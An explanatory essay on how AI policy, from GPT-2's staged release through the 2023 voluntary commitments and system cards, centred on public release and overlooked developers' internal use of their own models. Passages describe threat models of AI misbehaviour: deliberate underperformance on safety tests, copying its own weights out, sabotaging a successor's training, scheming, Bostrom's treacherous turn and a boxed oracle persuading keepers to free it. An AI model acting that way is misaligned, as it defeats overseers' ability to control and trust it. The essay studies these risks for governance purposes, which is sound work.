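# How a focus on public release led AI policy to overlook developers' own use of their models

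## What release, deployment and internal use mean

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and then sell or give away access to them. Their own staff also use the models to write software, run experiments and prepare the next model. AI policy, meaning both laws and the companies' published promises, has dealt mostly with access for outsiders. From 2019 to 2024, most rules for advanced AI began to apply when a model reached people outside the company that built it. Few covered what the company did with the model before then, a period that sometimes lasted months.

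Release means giving people outside the developer access to a model through a product such as ChatGPT, an API (which lets other firms' software send requests to the model), or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Many writers call this external deployment. Internal use, or internal deployment, means a developer's operational use of its own model inside the organisation, whether or not outsiders also have access.

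### From training to release

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, went through the usual stages of training, internal availability and public release. During training, a developer sets a model's weights by running it over very large amounts of text. GPT-4 was then a working system inside OpenAI for a period before the public could use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) puts this period at six months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also gives roughly six months, citing OpenAI's own technical report, and says the period included both internal use and safety testing. Release does not end internal use, because a developer's staff can keep using the same model, often with permissions that no customer has.

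It is hard to say how typical six months was, because the record is thin and consists of whatever dates companies and their employees happened to disclose. Delaney and colleagues think the period has since shortened, and point to GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before launch. They add that OpenAI may have had the model for longer, so three weeks is a minimum. Stix and colleagues collected a few other cases, including an Anthropic employee's remark that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Some systems are never released. Meta used a code-writing system called TestGen-LLM only in-house, for Instagram and Facebook. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has announced only one product, a safe superintelligence, so it would presumably keep every earlier model inside the company.

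The line between training and internal use is also blurry. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) treat a system as in development until it starts performing tasks and generating value for the organisation, at which point it is internally deployed. But they also observe that developers can retrain and rewire in-house systems continuously, with no customers demanding a stable version. Nobody has to announce when internal use begins, whereas anyone can look up a release date, which makes release a convenient trigger for duties and safeguards.

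### Why "deployment" misleads

Most policy texts call putting a model into service "deployment", but the word has two meanings. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used it to cover both internal deployment, for the developer's own use, and external deployment, to the public or to private customers. Other texts use it to mean only release. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, has developers review their safeguards before they decide to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The "or" implies that using a model internally is different from deploying it.

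Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed, to see how broadly "deploy" could be read. They concluded that in most of the texts the word could cover more than public or commercial release, and a few definitions expressly included internal use. A regulator might therefore be able to regulate internal use under existing wording, but a developer's lawyers could defend the narrower reading. Until a court or an agency chooses between the two readings, nobody knows which duties apply.

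The ambiguity also causes confusion outside the law. Safety tests that a developer finishes before release are usually called "pre-deployment testing". A reader who takes deployment in the broad sense will assume that these tests come before anyone relies on the model. "Pre-release testing" is more accurate, because the developer's engineers may already have been working with the model for weeks when the tests take place.

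### Two definitions and a test case

People who study internal deployment disagree about what it includes. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They say they drew on the International AI Safety Report, but the passage they quote from it does not contain the word "exclusively". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that word and defines internally deployed models as "models that are deployed within labs to conduct privileged tasks". Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure.

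A company can sell a coding model to the public while its own engineers use the same model to write the code that trains its successor. Something close to this already happens. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming tool that has written about 90% of its own code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a case closer to training. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours.

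Under the "exclusively" definition, the engineers' use of the coding model stops counting as internal deployment on the day the model is released, because customers then have it too, even though the engineers' work hasn't changed. But Stix and colleagues use "AI system" to include prompts and connected databases as well as the model, so a copy of the model connected to the company's private code might still count as a separate system that only the company has. Kwon and Casper seem to need a similar reading, because their definition is almost the same, yet their first example of the problem is Claude Code with access to Anthropic's private code.

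For Charnock and colleagues, this case counts both before and after release, because writing training code is a privileged task. They argue that the things outsiders want to know, such as how much autonomy the model has and what controls surround it, matter equally whether or not the public can also buy the model. Models that only the developer has do raise extra worries, mainly that outsiders cannot judge what the most advanced of them could do if stolen. Charnock and colleagues propose a separate term for these, "unreleased models".

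Charnock and colleagues' definition also has a gap. Its list of privileged tasks does not include one kind of use that worries Kwon and Casper, in which a company could run an unreleased model over its users' private data to make its feeds more addictive. Charnock and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model available only to its developer will very likely be used for privileged tasks too. That is plausible for an AI laboratory, but less obviously so for a social media company.

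Delaney and colleagues use an intermediate definition of "internal use". It covers unreleased models, and released models when the in-house version has enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model writes training code | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Released model writes training code, with access that customers lack | Counts only if the in-house set-up is a separate system | Counts | Counts |
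| Released model writes training code, in the customers' version with no extra access | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| Unreleased model analyses user data | Counts | Not by this task alone | Counts |

The "exclusively" definition is too narrow for judging rules that take effect at release, because it covers only internal use before release, when the rules do not yet apply. Such rules can also miss internal use after release, since the tests may have covered the customers' version while staff use another with fewer refusals and more permissions.

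### How much work the models do in-house

Nearly all the figures on the scale of internal use come from the developers themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% counts only lines that went into production. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim, from 2025. Lines of code also measure only quantity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

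Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where the AI does large pieces under close direction. Claude did not work fully on its own in any measured area. Around 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were running at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

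Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's engineers generate the code with the company's own Gemini models, and human developers review it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) cautioned that the timescales Pichai cited are close to impossible to fact-check. The figure also covers software for search, maps, phones and much else, so a large part of it probably has nothing to do with building AI.

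None of these shares separates released models from unreleased ones, but one poll covers a model that the public could not yet use. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees about Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used in-house for about six weeks before announcing it. The median respondent estimated that their output was about four times what it would have been without any AI model. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate such effects. Even a much smaller gain would mean that an unreleased model was already changing the pace of research at the company that built it.

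### How internal use differs from release

Internal use differs from customer use in what the model can reach and in what people can do to it. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, whereas an in-house research system may read private code, change it, and start training runs. Customers work through a fixed interface that meters and logs their use. Some employees can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who can edit it freely could tell the model to serve that employee's own interests. They also concede that, when they wrote, there was no public evidence of what permissions developers actually grant. In much of this part of their account, they reason about what would be useful to a company.

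Safeguards differ too, and the best-documented example is the helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests without the refusals that developers add for the public. Kwon and Casper report that AI companies often use such versions for research. According to Stix and colleagues, safeguards can be expected to be weaker in-house generally, because they tend to reduce capability somewhat and because a company's reputation depends less on what its own staff see. However, by Raj's account, an automatic monitor checks every action of Anthropic's research agents before it takes effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Few customers run anything similar. The protection missing in-house is mostly against misuse by the user, whom the company trusts.

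Outsiders can learn about a released model because users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it, and competitors analyze it. Internal use produces none of this information, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot work out independently which systems a company runs or what it uses them for. Anthropic agrees that the problem exists. When it presented its September figures, it wrote, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

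Three risks come up again and again in this literature:

- **Misbehaving systems.** A model might take harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as underperforming on purpose in a safety test, copying its own weights out of the company, or sabotaging the training of its successor. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, by a model that does AI research. They cite controlled experiments in which models schemed, though incompetently.
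- **Insider threats.** An employee or contractor with privileged access might misuse, steal or alter a model. A capable model without refusals makes such a person more dangerous, and the model is itself worth stealing.
- **Theft of weights.** Whoever holds a copy can strip out the safety training and run the model beyond the developer's control.

Theft is the hardest risk to classify as specific to internal use. Delaney and colleagues doubt that outside hackers would find an in-house model any easier to steal than a released one whose weights the developer keeps secret, and it might be harder. Internal use does change how valuable the stolen model would be, since the newest model is usually the most capable, and how many insiders and AI agents have some way to reach it.

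### The claim in four steps

Release-centred framing means treating "should this model be released, and how?" as the main safety question, so that an unreleased model counts as safe by default. The case against it runs as follows:

1. Policy instruments tied their duties to release.
2. Testing, reporting and scrutiny followed those duties.
3. Internal use therefore got less attention than its risk warranted.
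4. It would have got more attention under another framing.

Anyone can check whether duties depended on release by reading the policy instruments, and whether testing and reporting followed the same pattern by looking at what developers tested, when, and for whom. Kwon and Casper give both points some support. They trace the gaps in AI law to assumptions inherited from product regulation: that development and deployment are separate periods, that risk comes from outside users, and that obligations begin when a product enters the market. There are exceptions, such as SB 53, so the claim can only be about instruments in general, not every one.

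It is harder to show that internal use got less attention than it deserved, because that requires an estimate of the risk, and the people best placed to make one work for the developers. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. The hardest claim to show is that policymakers would have paid more attention under another framing, because this counterfactual can be tested only against the whole history. They might have neglected internal use under any framing for as long as the models were too weak to do much inside a company, or because they could not see how developers were using them.

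## GPT-2 and the question of whether to publish

Before 2019, some writers on the dangers of advanced AI expected the trouble to start inside the laboratory, with the system itself. Others worried that outsiders would get hold of the technology and misuse it. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its new language model, GPT-2, because it was worried about outsiders, and the argument that followed was about publishing.

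### Confinement and misuse

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is about controlling a dangerous machine. It considers an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical system, possibly far more intelligent than any person, that only answers questions. Armstrong and his co-authors found considerable difficulties even with this restriction. People read the answers and act on them, so the system can still affect the world through them, and a clever enough system might use them to talk its keepers into letting it out.

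Nick Bostrom went further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He discussed "boxing", which means cutting a system off from networks and machinery and limiting whom it can talk to, and "tripwires", automatic checks that shut the system down at signs of danger. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, to win its developers' trust, and pursues its own goals once they can no longer stop it. If Bostrom is right, good test results prove little, the risk begins when the developer's own staff first run the system, and public access matters much less. But he was writing about machines that nobody knew how to build, so he could not check his reasoning against a real system.

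*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covered AI that already existed or might exist within five years. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford, and its 26 authors included OpenAI staff. It described criminals who automate personalised phishing emails, attackers who turn consumer drones into weapons, and propagandists who tailor their messages to each reader. It considered only cases in which somebody used AI, or broke into an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It left unintended harm to the literature on AI safety. It also set aside the risk that competing developers would cut corners on safety, though it called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

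Brundage and colleagues' proposals fit this threat. Researchers might assess the risks of a result before publishing it, or share it only with trusted organisations. Companies might offer a capability such as image recognition as an online service, which customers could use without seeing the technical details. They called this "central access licensing".

OpenAI's own summary of the report quoted its warning that "powerful private actors", a group that could include AI developers, could use AI tools for harm. But the report covers only deliberate harm. If an AI system sabotaged its developer's work without anyone asking it to, that would count as an accident and fall outside the report's scope.

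People at OpenAI already thought this way. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, noted that Brundage had joined OpenAI and was heavily involved in the decision about the model (Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*).

### How OpenAI released the model in stages

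OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue a user's opening, sometimes for several coherent paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold that version, along with the training data and training code. It published a much smaller version, a technical paper, and the code needed to generate text.

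The announcement listed four possible malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. In each case, OpenAI had in mind someone outside the company who had obtained the model.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It accepted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said that withholding the model would limit who could do so first and give the field time to talk about the consequences. The company promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

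In May, OpenAI adopted two methods for the rest of the process. With staged release, it would publish larger versions one at a time and look for harm in between. With partnership-based sharing, it would give selected researchers the larger versions early. The public got the second-smallest version that month, while partners in AI and security got the two largest. OpenAI listed what it had considered before this step:

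- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model, and how much work a person still had to do
- how soon others were likely to replicate and publish the model
- evidence of use "in the wild", and informed guesses about uses nobody could observe
- demonstrations of what the model could do, such as a generator of product reviews
- demand for the model for beneficial purposes
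- advice from experts and other interested parties

These are reasonable questions about a model being released to the public, and none of them is about how OpenAI's own staff used it.

OpenAI released the third version in August. It released the last, with code and weights, on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the same day.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Original figure for the same version |
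|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

The table has two sets of figures for the four model sizes because OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first. In the notes accompanying its code, OpenAI explained that the original counts "were wrong due to an error". Articles from early 2019 therefore mention a 117M and a 345M model, while later ones call the same two models 124M and 355M.

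### What the partners found

Four universities studied the models for OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed the text, and OpenAI reported the results in August. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out some of the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign presumably would.

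In a later comparison by Cornell, readers gave the 355M version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774M version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the full model. It reasoned that the public already had the 774M version, so the final release would add only the risk that the full model posed beyond that version.

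A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on chosen texts, and got versions that wrote propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The University of Texas studied how well software could detect the fine-tuned model's output, and the University of Oregon looked for bias.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of text from the full model. The company thought this too low for a detector working alone, and in August it had said that a deployed detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Accuracy has to be this high because there is so much genuine writing online. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine post in twenty will flag 50,000 in every million.

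*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on the GPT-2 release, mentions "minimal evidence of misuse", while the company's blog post says "no strong evidence". OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases.

That is weak evidence about the most capable attackers. *Release Strategies* divides potential attackers into tiers by skill and resources, and the most capable would try not to leave traces OpenAI could find. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. The quiet nine months also do not show that staged release worked. Staging may have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may never have been very useful to criminals, and nobody can tell which without a comparison.

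### The case for release and the case for withholding

Howard published his article the day after the announcement. Many researchers had dismissed OpenAI's decision as a publicity stunt, and he wanted to argue for release more carefully.

He first estimated the cost of building a copy. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. He assumed that faster methods would roughly cancel out the new model's longer training, so eighty processors could train it in a month. That would cost about $50,000 at the rental prices of the time, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A team could instead buy eight processors and finish in ten months for about $20,000.

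A foreign government trying to disrupt an election would hardly notice such a sum, but many small organisations could not afford it. Howard therefore argued that withholding the model would do little to stop the most serious attackers and would keep the technology from people who might build defences or learn what it could do. But he also compared sudden publication to a "zero-day" attack in computer security, which exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to fix it, and he did not want such releases to become normal in AI. He ended with "Frankly, I don't know" on whether OpenAI should release the model.

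Eric Zelikman, a student at Stanford, defended the company in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried mainly about astroturfing, or faking popular support. When somebody sent American regulators a mass of fake comments against net neutrality, people could tell they were fake because they were nearly identical. A language model could word every comment differently at almost no cost.

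Zelikman did not think people could easily adapt. Websites could verify every user, but that would largely end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but they would then live in echo chambers. Longer and more complicated posts would help only until the models improved.

But Zelikman also expected someone to publish a copy within a few months, and he admitted that large companies and governments, which had the most to gain from such a model, could build their own. His case for withholding GPT-2 therefore depended more on the need for practice than on keeping the model out of the wrong hands. Researchers and lawmakers needed to work out rules for publishing dangerous models, and he thought it better to start with a case where mistakes would do little harm. In the meantime, OpenAI could share the model with non-profit institutions under contract.

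The two men agreed more than the titles suggest. Both expected others to replicate the model and saw some value in delaying its release. They differed on whether defenders would gain more from extra time or from having the model.

Events over the next few months gave each of them some support. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so Howard was right that others could do it. None had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided not to release a large version, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had made the same decision about a similar model called Grover. By November, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, one replication was public and the maker of another had held it back. Other developers had also released larger language models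 by then. The delay was real but short, and for a while several laboratories followed OpenAI's example, roughly as Zelikman had hoped.

Zelikman also came close to addressing developers' own use of their models. He wanted rules on how corporations use generative models as well as how they distribute them, and he wanted someone held accountable when a company "negligently or maliciously releases or uses AI and causes harm". But his examples were of corporations and governments influencing the public, and he did not discuss a developer using a model for its own research.

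### What was left to decide

After GPT-2, developers chose which version of a model to release, when, and to whom. Their options ranged from cautiously keeping the model in-house to boldly publishing everything at once.

Keeping a model in-house lowers the risk of misuse by outsiders about as much as possible, because people cannot misuse a model they cannot access. But it may do nothing about the threat Bostrom described, because the developer is still running the model.

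OpenAI had the full GPT-2 in-house for all nine months of the staged release, longer than the roughly six months it later had GPT-4 before releasing it. OpenAI's posts describe some of the in-house work from that time, such as building the detector and probing the model for bias. All the work they describe was either preparation for release or a study of its effects.

GPT-2 posed little danger inside OpenAI. It could only continue a piece of text. On familiar subjects it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and OpenAI noted that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The closest thing to how AI developers use their models today was probably Deep TabNine, a code-completion tool that an outside developer built on GPT-2 that summer. An employee with bad intentions could have leaked the weights, but that would have amounted to an early release, which the debate already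 covered. Stealing the weights would have saved a thief the $50,000 to $100,000 that Howard thought it would cost to reproduce the model. Rules on internal use would have prevented almost no harm, so it was reasonable to leave them out of the debate.

However, OpenAI said it had completed the staged release, even after others had published larger models, to give the field a "test case" that would help developers of more powerful systems. If GPT-2 mattered mainly as practice for those systems, the fact that it was harmless inside the company is a poor reason to have left internal use out of the exercise.

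One could reply that OpenAI was able to rehearse a release because it had a model to release, while in 2019 no model did enough work inside a company for anyone to rehearse controls on its internal use. This reply is a reconstruction, since neither Howard nor Zelikman raised the objection and OpenAI's posts do not address it. In any case, GPT-2's weakness excuses the omission only for models about as weak. The important question for later policy is whether people kept treating unreleased models as safe once models could do much more.

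### From publication norms to structured access

OpenAI wanted the whole field to agree on publication norms, or shared expectations about when researchers should publish risky results and when they should withhold them. In March 2019 it discussed these norms at a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups. In June the two began a joint project to draw up questions that scientists could ask themselves before publishing.

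Even talking to other organisations about unpublished models was awkward. OpenAI said it meant being candid about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to approach. The aim of these conversations was still to decide what to publish.

Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, thought the debate focused too much on information. A model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed a new central question: "how should access to this technology be structured?"

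His example of what goes wrong otherwise is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Withholding the code therefore could not separate good uses from bad ones. Published information also tends to spread, and nobody can take it back.

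Structured access relies on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for which purposes, and what it will do for them. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards, or from building a copy without them. Both are easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers and customers reach it through an API. Shevlane's early example is GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to approved users this way in 2020, partly for commercial reasons. This arrangement is close to the central access licensing that Brundage and colleagues had suggested two years earlier.

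For managing outside users, this was clearly better than publishing the model file, because the developer could watch how people used the model, block those who broke the rules, and withdraw a feature that turned out to be harmful.

Offering GPT-3 as a restricted service also changed OpenAI's own position. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, anyone with suitable hardware had the same model as its staff. With GPT-3, the company kept the weights, so the gap between its staff and outsiders remained after release. From then on, outsiders could no longer infer what a developer could do with its model from what customers could do with it.

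Shevlane's idea of structured access could also apply to employees. He defines it as a controlled interaction between a system and its user, and an engineer at the company is a user. A developer could log its engineers' requests, restrict who may change a model's instructions, and keep most people from accessing the weights. However, his main examples are services for customers, and his stated aim is to prevent dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible. He also addresses the concern that structured access gives developers too much power, replying that other bodies could make the decisions about access or governments could regulate them.

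### The "fully closed" end of Solaiman's gradient

Irene Solaiman, lead author of *Release Strategies*, later moved to Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) placed the choices that developers had made since 2018 on a scale with six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access to the system or its components | DeepMind's Gopher |
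| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model and all its components, including training data | BLOOM |

A fully closed system is accessible only to its developer, and sometimes only to one part of the organisation. At the extreme, outsiders do not know that it exists, even after training is complete. This description closely fits the unreleased models that developers now use in-house.

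Solaiman described a trade-off along the whole scale, in which openness makes a system easier to audit and study but its risks harder to control. Closed systems allow the most control but get the least outside scrutiny, because only the developer can research them and the samples it chooses to publish may be cherry-picked.

She was also concerned that a few rich companies have too much influence over how AI systems behave and where the field goes, because they have the data, computers and commercial reach to build and deploy the strongest systems. The people most affected by AI rarely work at these companies, and the companies can punish dissent. She wanted systems audited both before and after deployment, because some effects may not show up beforehand.

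So she saw two of the problems that people now raise about internal use: concentrated power and the lack of outside checks. But her paper considers closed systems as things that outsiders cannot study or share in. It does not discuss how the developer might meanwhile use one in its own work, such as to write software or train its next model.

The scale makes this easy to miss because it places each system by what outsiders can do with it. The developer has full access at all six levels, so its access never affects where a system is placed. GPT-3 is at the API level because customers used it through an API, although OpenAI's own staff had the weights.

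The claim that closed systems are easier to control also depends on who might cause the harm. Many of the safeguards Solaiman lists, such as rate limits, content filters and user accounts, control how customers use the model. Closing a system removes the customers and most of the risk these safeguards address, but it doesn't reduce the risk from insiders or from the system itself misbehaving. Those risks might be hardest to control in a fully closed system.

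The paper can't fairly be faulted for focusing on release, since that was its subject and in early 2023 there was still little evidence that models could do serious work inside a company. But her practical advice was also tied to release. She wrote that safeguards work best when developers introduce them at release, and that a company's internal risk policies should set out what to weigh before it chooses a release option. A developer could follow both recommendations and still have no rules for a model it had decided not to release.

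Solaiman found that restricted access to language models had become more common after GPT-2's staged release. Solaiman also found that the number of closed systems of all kinds rose sharply after 2021, and that Google and DeepMind developed them most often. Some safety researchers were still writing about dangers inside the laboratory in 2022, but the debate about release had no category for a closed model that its developer was actively using. The American government was about to ask the leading companies for their first joint commitments.

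## The 2023 voluntary commitments and testing before release

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House about their future AI models. *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises were voluntary, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The exact wording of the promises matters because sixteen companies repeated much of it in Seoul the following year.

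### Which models the promises covered

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments. Those about particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The example given is a model more powerful than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and any other model released at the time.

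GPT-4 itself therefore fell outside these promises, and so did OpenAI's own use of it. A stronger successor could be covered before its release, because the test compares a model with released models, regardless of whether that model has been released. Unreleased models were the most likely to qualify, since they were usually a company's most capable.

The word "current" is ambiguous, though. If it means July 2023, every later model above GPT-4's level is in scope. If it means the frontier at any given time, an in-house model could drop out of scope when a rival released a better one, although nothing had changed inside the company that built it.

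### What set off each promise

The first promise was red-teaming, in which people look for a model's flaws by trying to make it do harmful things. The one-line version commits companies to red-teaming "models or systems" and does not mention release. In the paragraph below it, companies commit to developing a testing regime, drawing on independent experts, "for all major public releases of new models within scope", so a company that never released a model would not have to do this testing.

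The requirement to test before release comes from the introduction and the official summaries, as the detailed promise does not contain the word "before". The introduction gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public. Among the summaries, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes testing of AI systems "before their release". The commitments did not specify how long before release the testing had to happen or what it had to include. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the companies had agreed on no common tests or benchmarks.

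Because the promise was voluntary, no court would rule on its meaning, and each company could choose the reading it preferred. The one-line version arguably committed the companies to red-teaming unreleased models as well, but the more detailed wording supports the narrower reading, which excludes those models.

The companies agreed to test for bias, cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, the use of tools and control of physical systems, and the capacity of models to copy themselves. A model that could copy itself could first do so on the developer's own computers, before release, but the schedule for testing was set by release.

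The companies also promised to publish reports on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests "for all new significant model public releases within scope". They said users should understand the systems they use. That is a good reason to publish a report with a product, but it gives a company no reason to publish anything about a model that only its employees use.

| Promise | Trigger | Does it reach internal use? |
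|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, including by outside experts | A major public release | Only if the company later releases the model |
| Sharing information about capabilities and risks with companies and governments | None stated | Possibly, but companies choose what to share |
| Protecting unreleased weights | Having the weights of a model in scope | It covers theft and leaks, but not use |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | Having a system in scope, though outsiders need some access to test it | Barely |
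| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | Public availability of the system | No |
| Public reports | A significant public release | Only in what a report happens to disclose at release |
| Research on societal risks | None stated | Not as a rule on use |
| Building AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change | None stated | Not as a rule on use |

### Unreleased weights as property

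The promise about weights is the only one that mentions unreleased models. The companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as "core intellectual property for their business". They would limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and work with the weights in a secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

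This commitment applies as soon as the weights exist, so it is an exception to the pattern of tying commitments to release. It also addresses the serious risk of theft, since an insider-threat programme might catch an employee who was about to leak the weights.

But an engineer can use a model without touching its weights, by typing a request into an internal tool that runs the model on the company's servers. A company could therefore lock the weights away exactly as it had promised and still let every employee use the model, with no refusals and no logs, to search for ways into other companies' networks. It could also let the model rewrite training code without supervision. The promise required companies to protect the model as property but did not restrict how they used it.

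The detailed version of the commitment covers employees who steal a model but not those who misuse it, though the phrase "insider threat" in the one-line version could be read to include both. It describes protections like those for "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", which companies design to stop secrets from getting out. Even the one promise about unreleased models was therefore meant to prevent a release that the company had not approved.

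### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models before and after deployment. Six months later, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union acknowledged the chair's statement on this testing.

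Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to do the government's share of the work. By May 2024 the two were coordinating their methods, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after public release. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published their results under the label "pre-deployment evaluation".

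These agreements went further than the July promises by letting public officials examine a model before its release, instead of depending on the company's account of it. But the planned release still determined which models the institutes saw and roughly when. The company's staff could be using a model before and during the institutes' tests.

There were practical reasons to test models just before release. Developers keep changing their models in-house, so a test of an early version may be a poor guide to the one customers get. The institutes were also new and could test only a few models, so it was sensible to choose those that millions of people were about to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later criticised this timing because it leaves out developers' internal use of models before release.

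### System cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, the tests it ran, and the safeguards it added. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the voluntary commitments at the White House, and other developers adopted similar documents. Once developers had promised public reports, governments could expect one with every major release.

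System cards do contain information about internal use, and several of the dates known to outsiders come from the cards or from the technical reports published with them. Delaney and colleagues used the system card for Claude Mythos Preview to establish that the model became available inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026. According to the same card, helpful-only versions existed alongside the standard model during training. Anthropic used one of them in a trial on virology protocols, which compared people assisted by that version with people who had an older model or no model.

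Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so outsiders learned about the model's six weeks in-house only after they had ended, as with GPT-4's six months. A system card published at launch lets outsiders judge the decision to release a model, though only on the day of release. It comes too late for them to object to how the company used the model before then.

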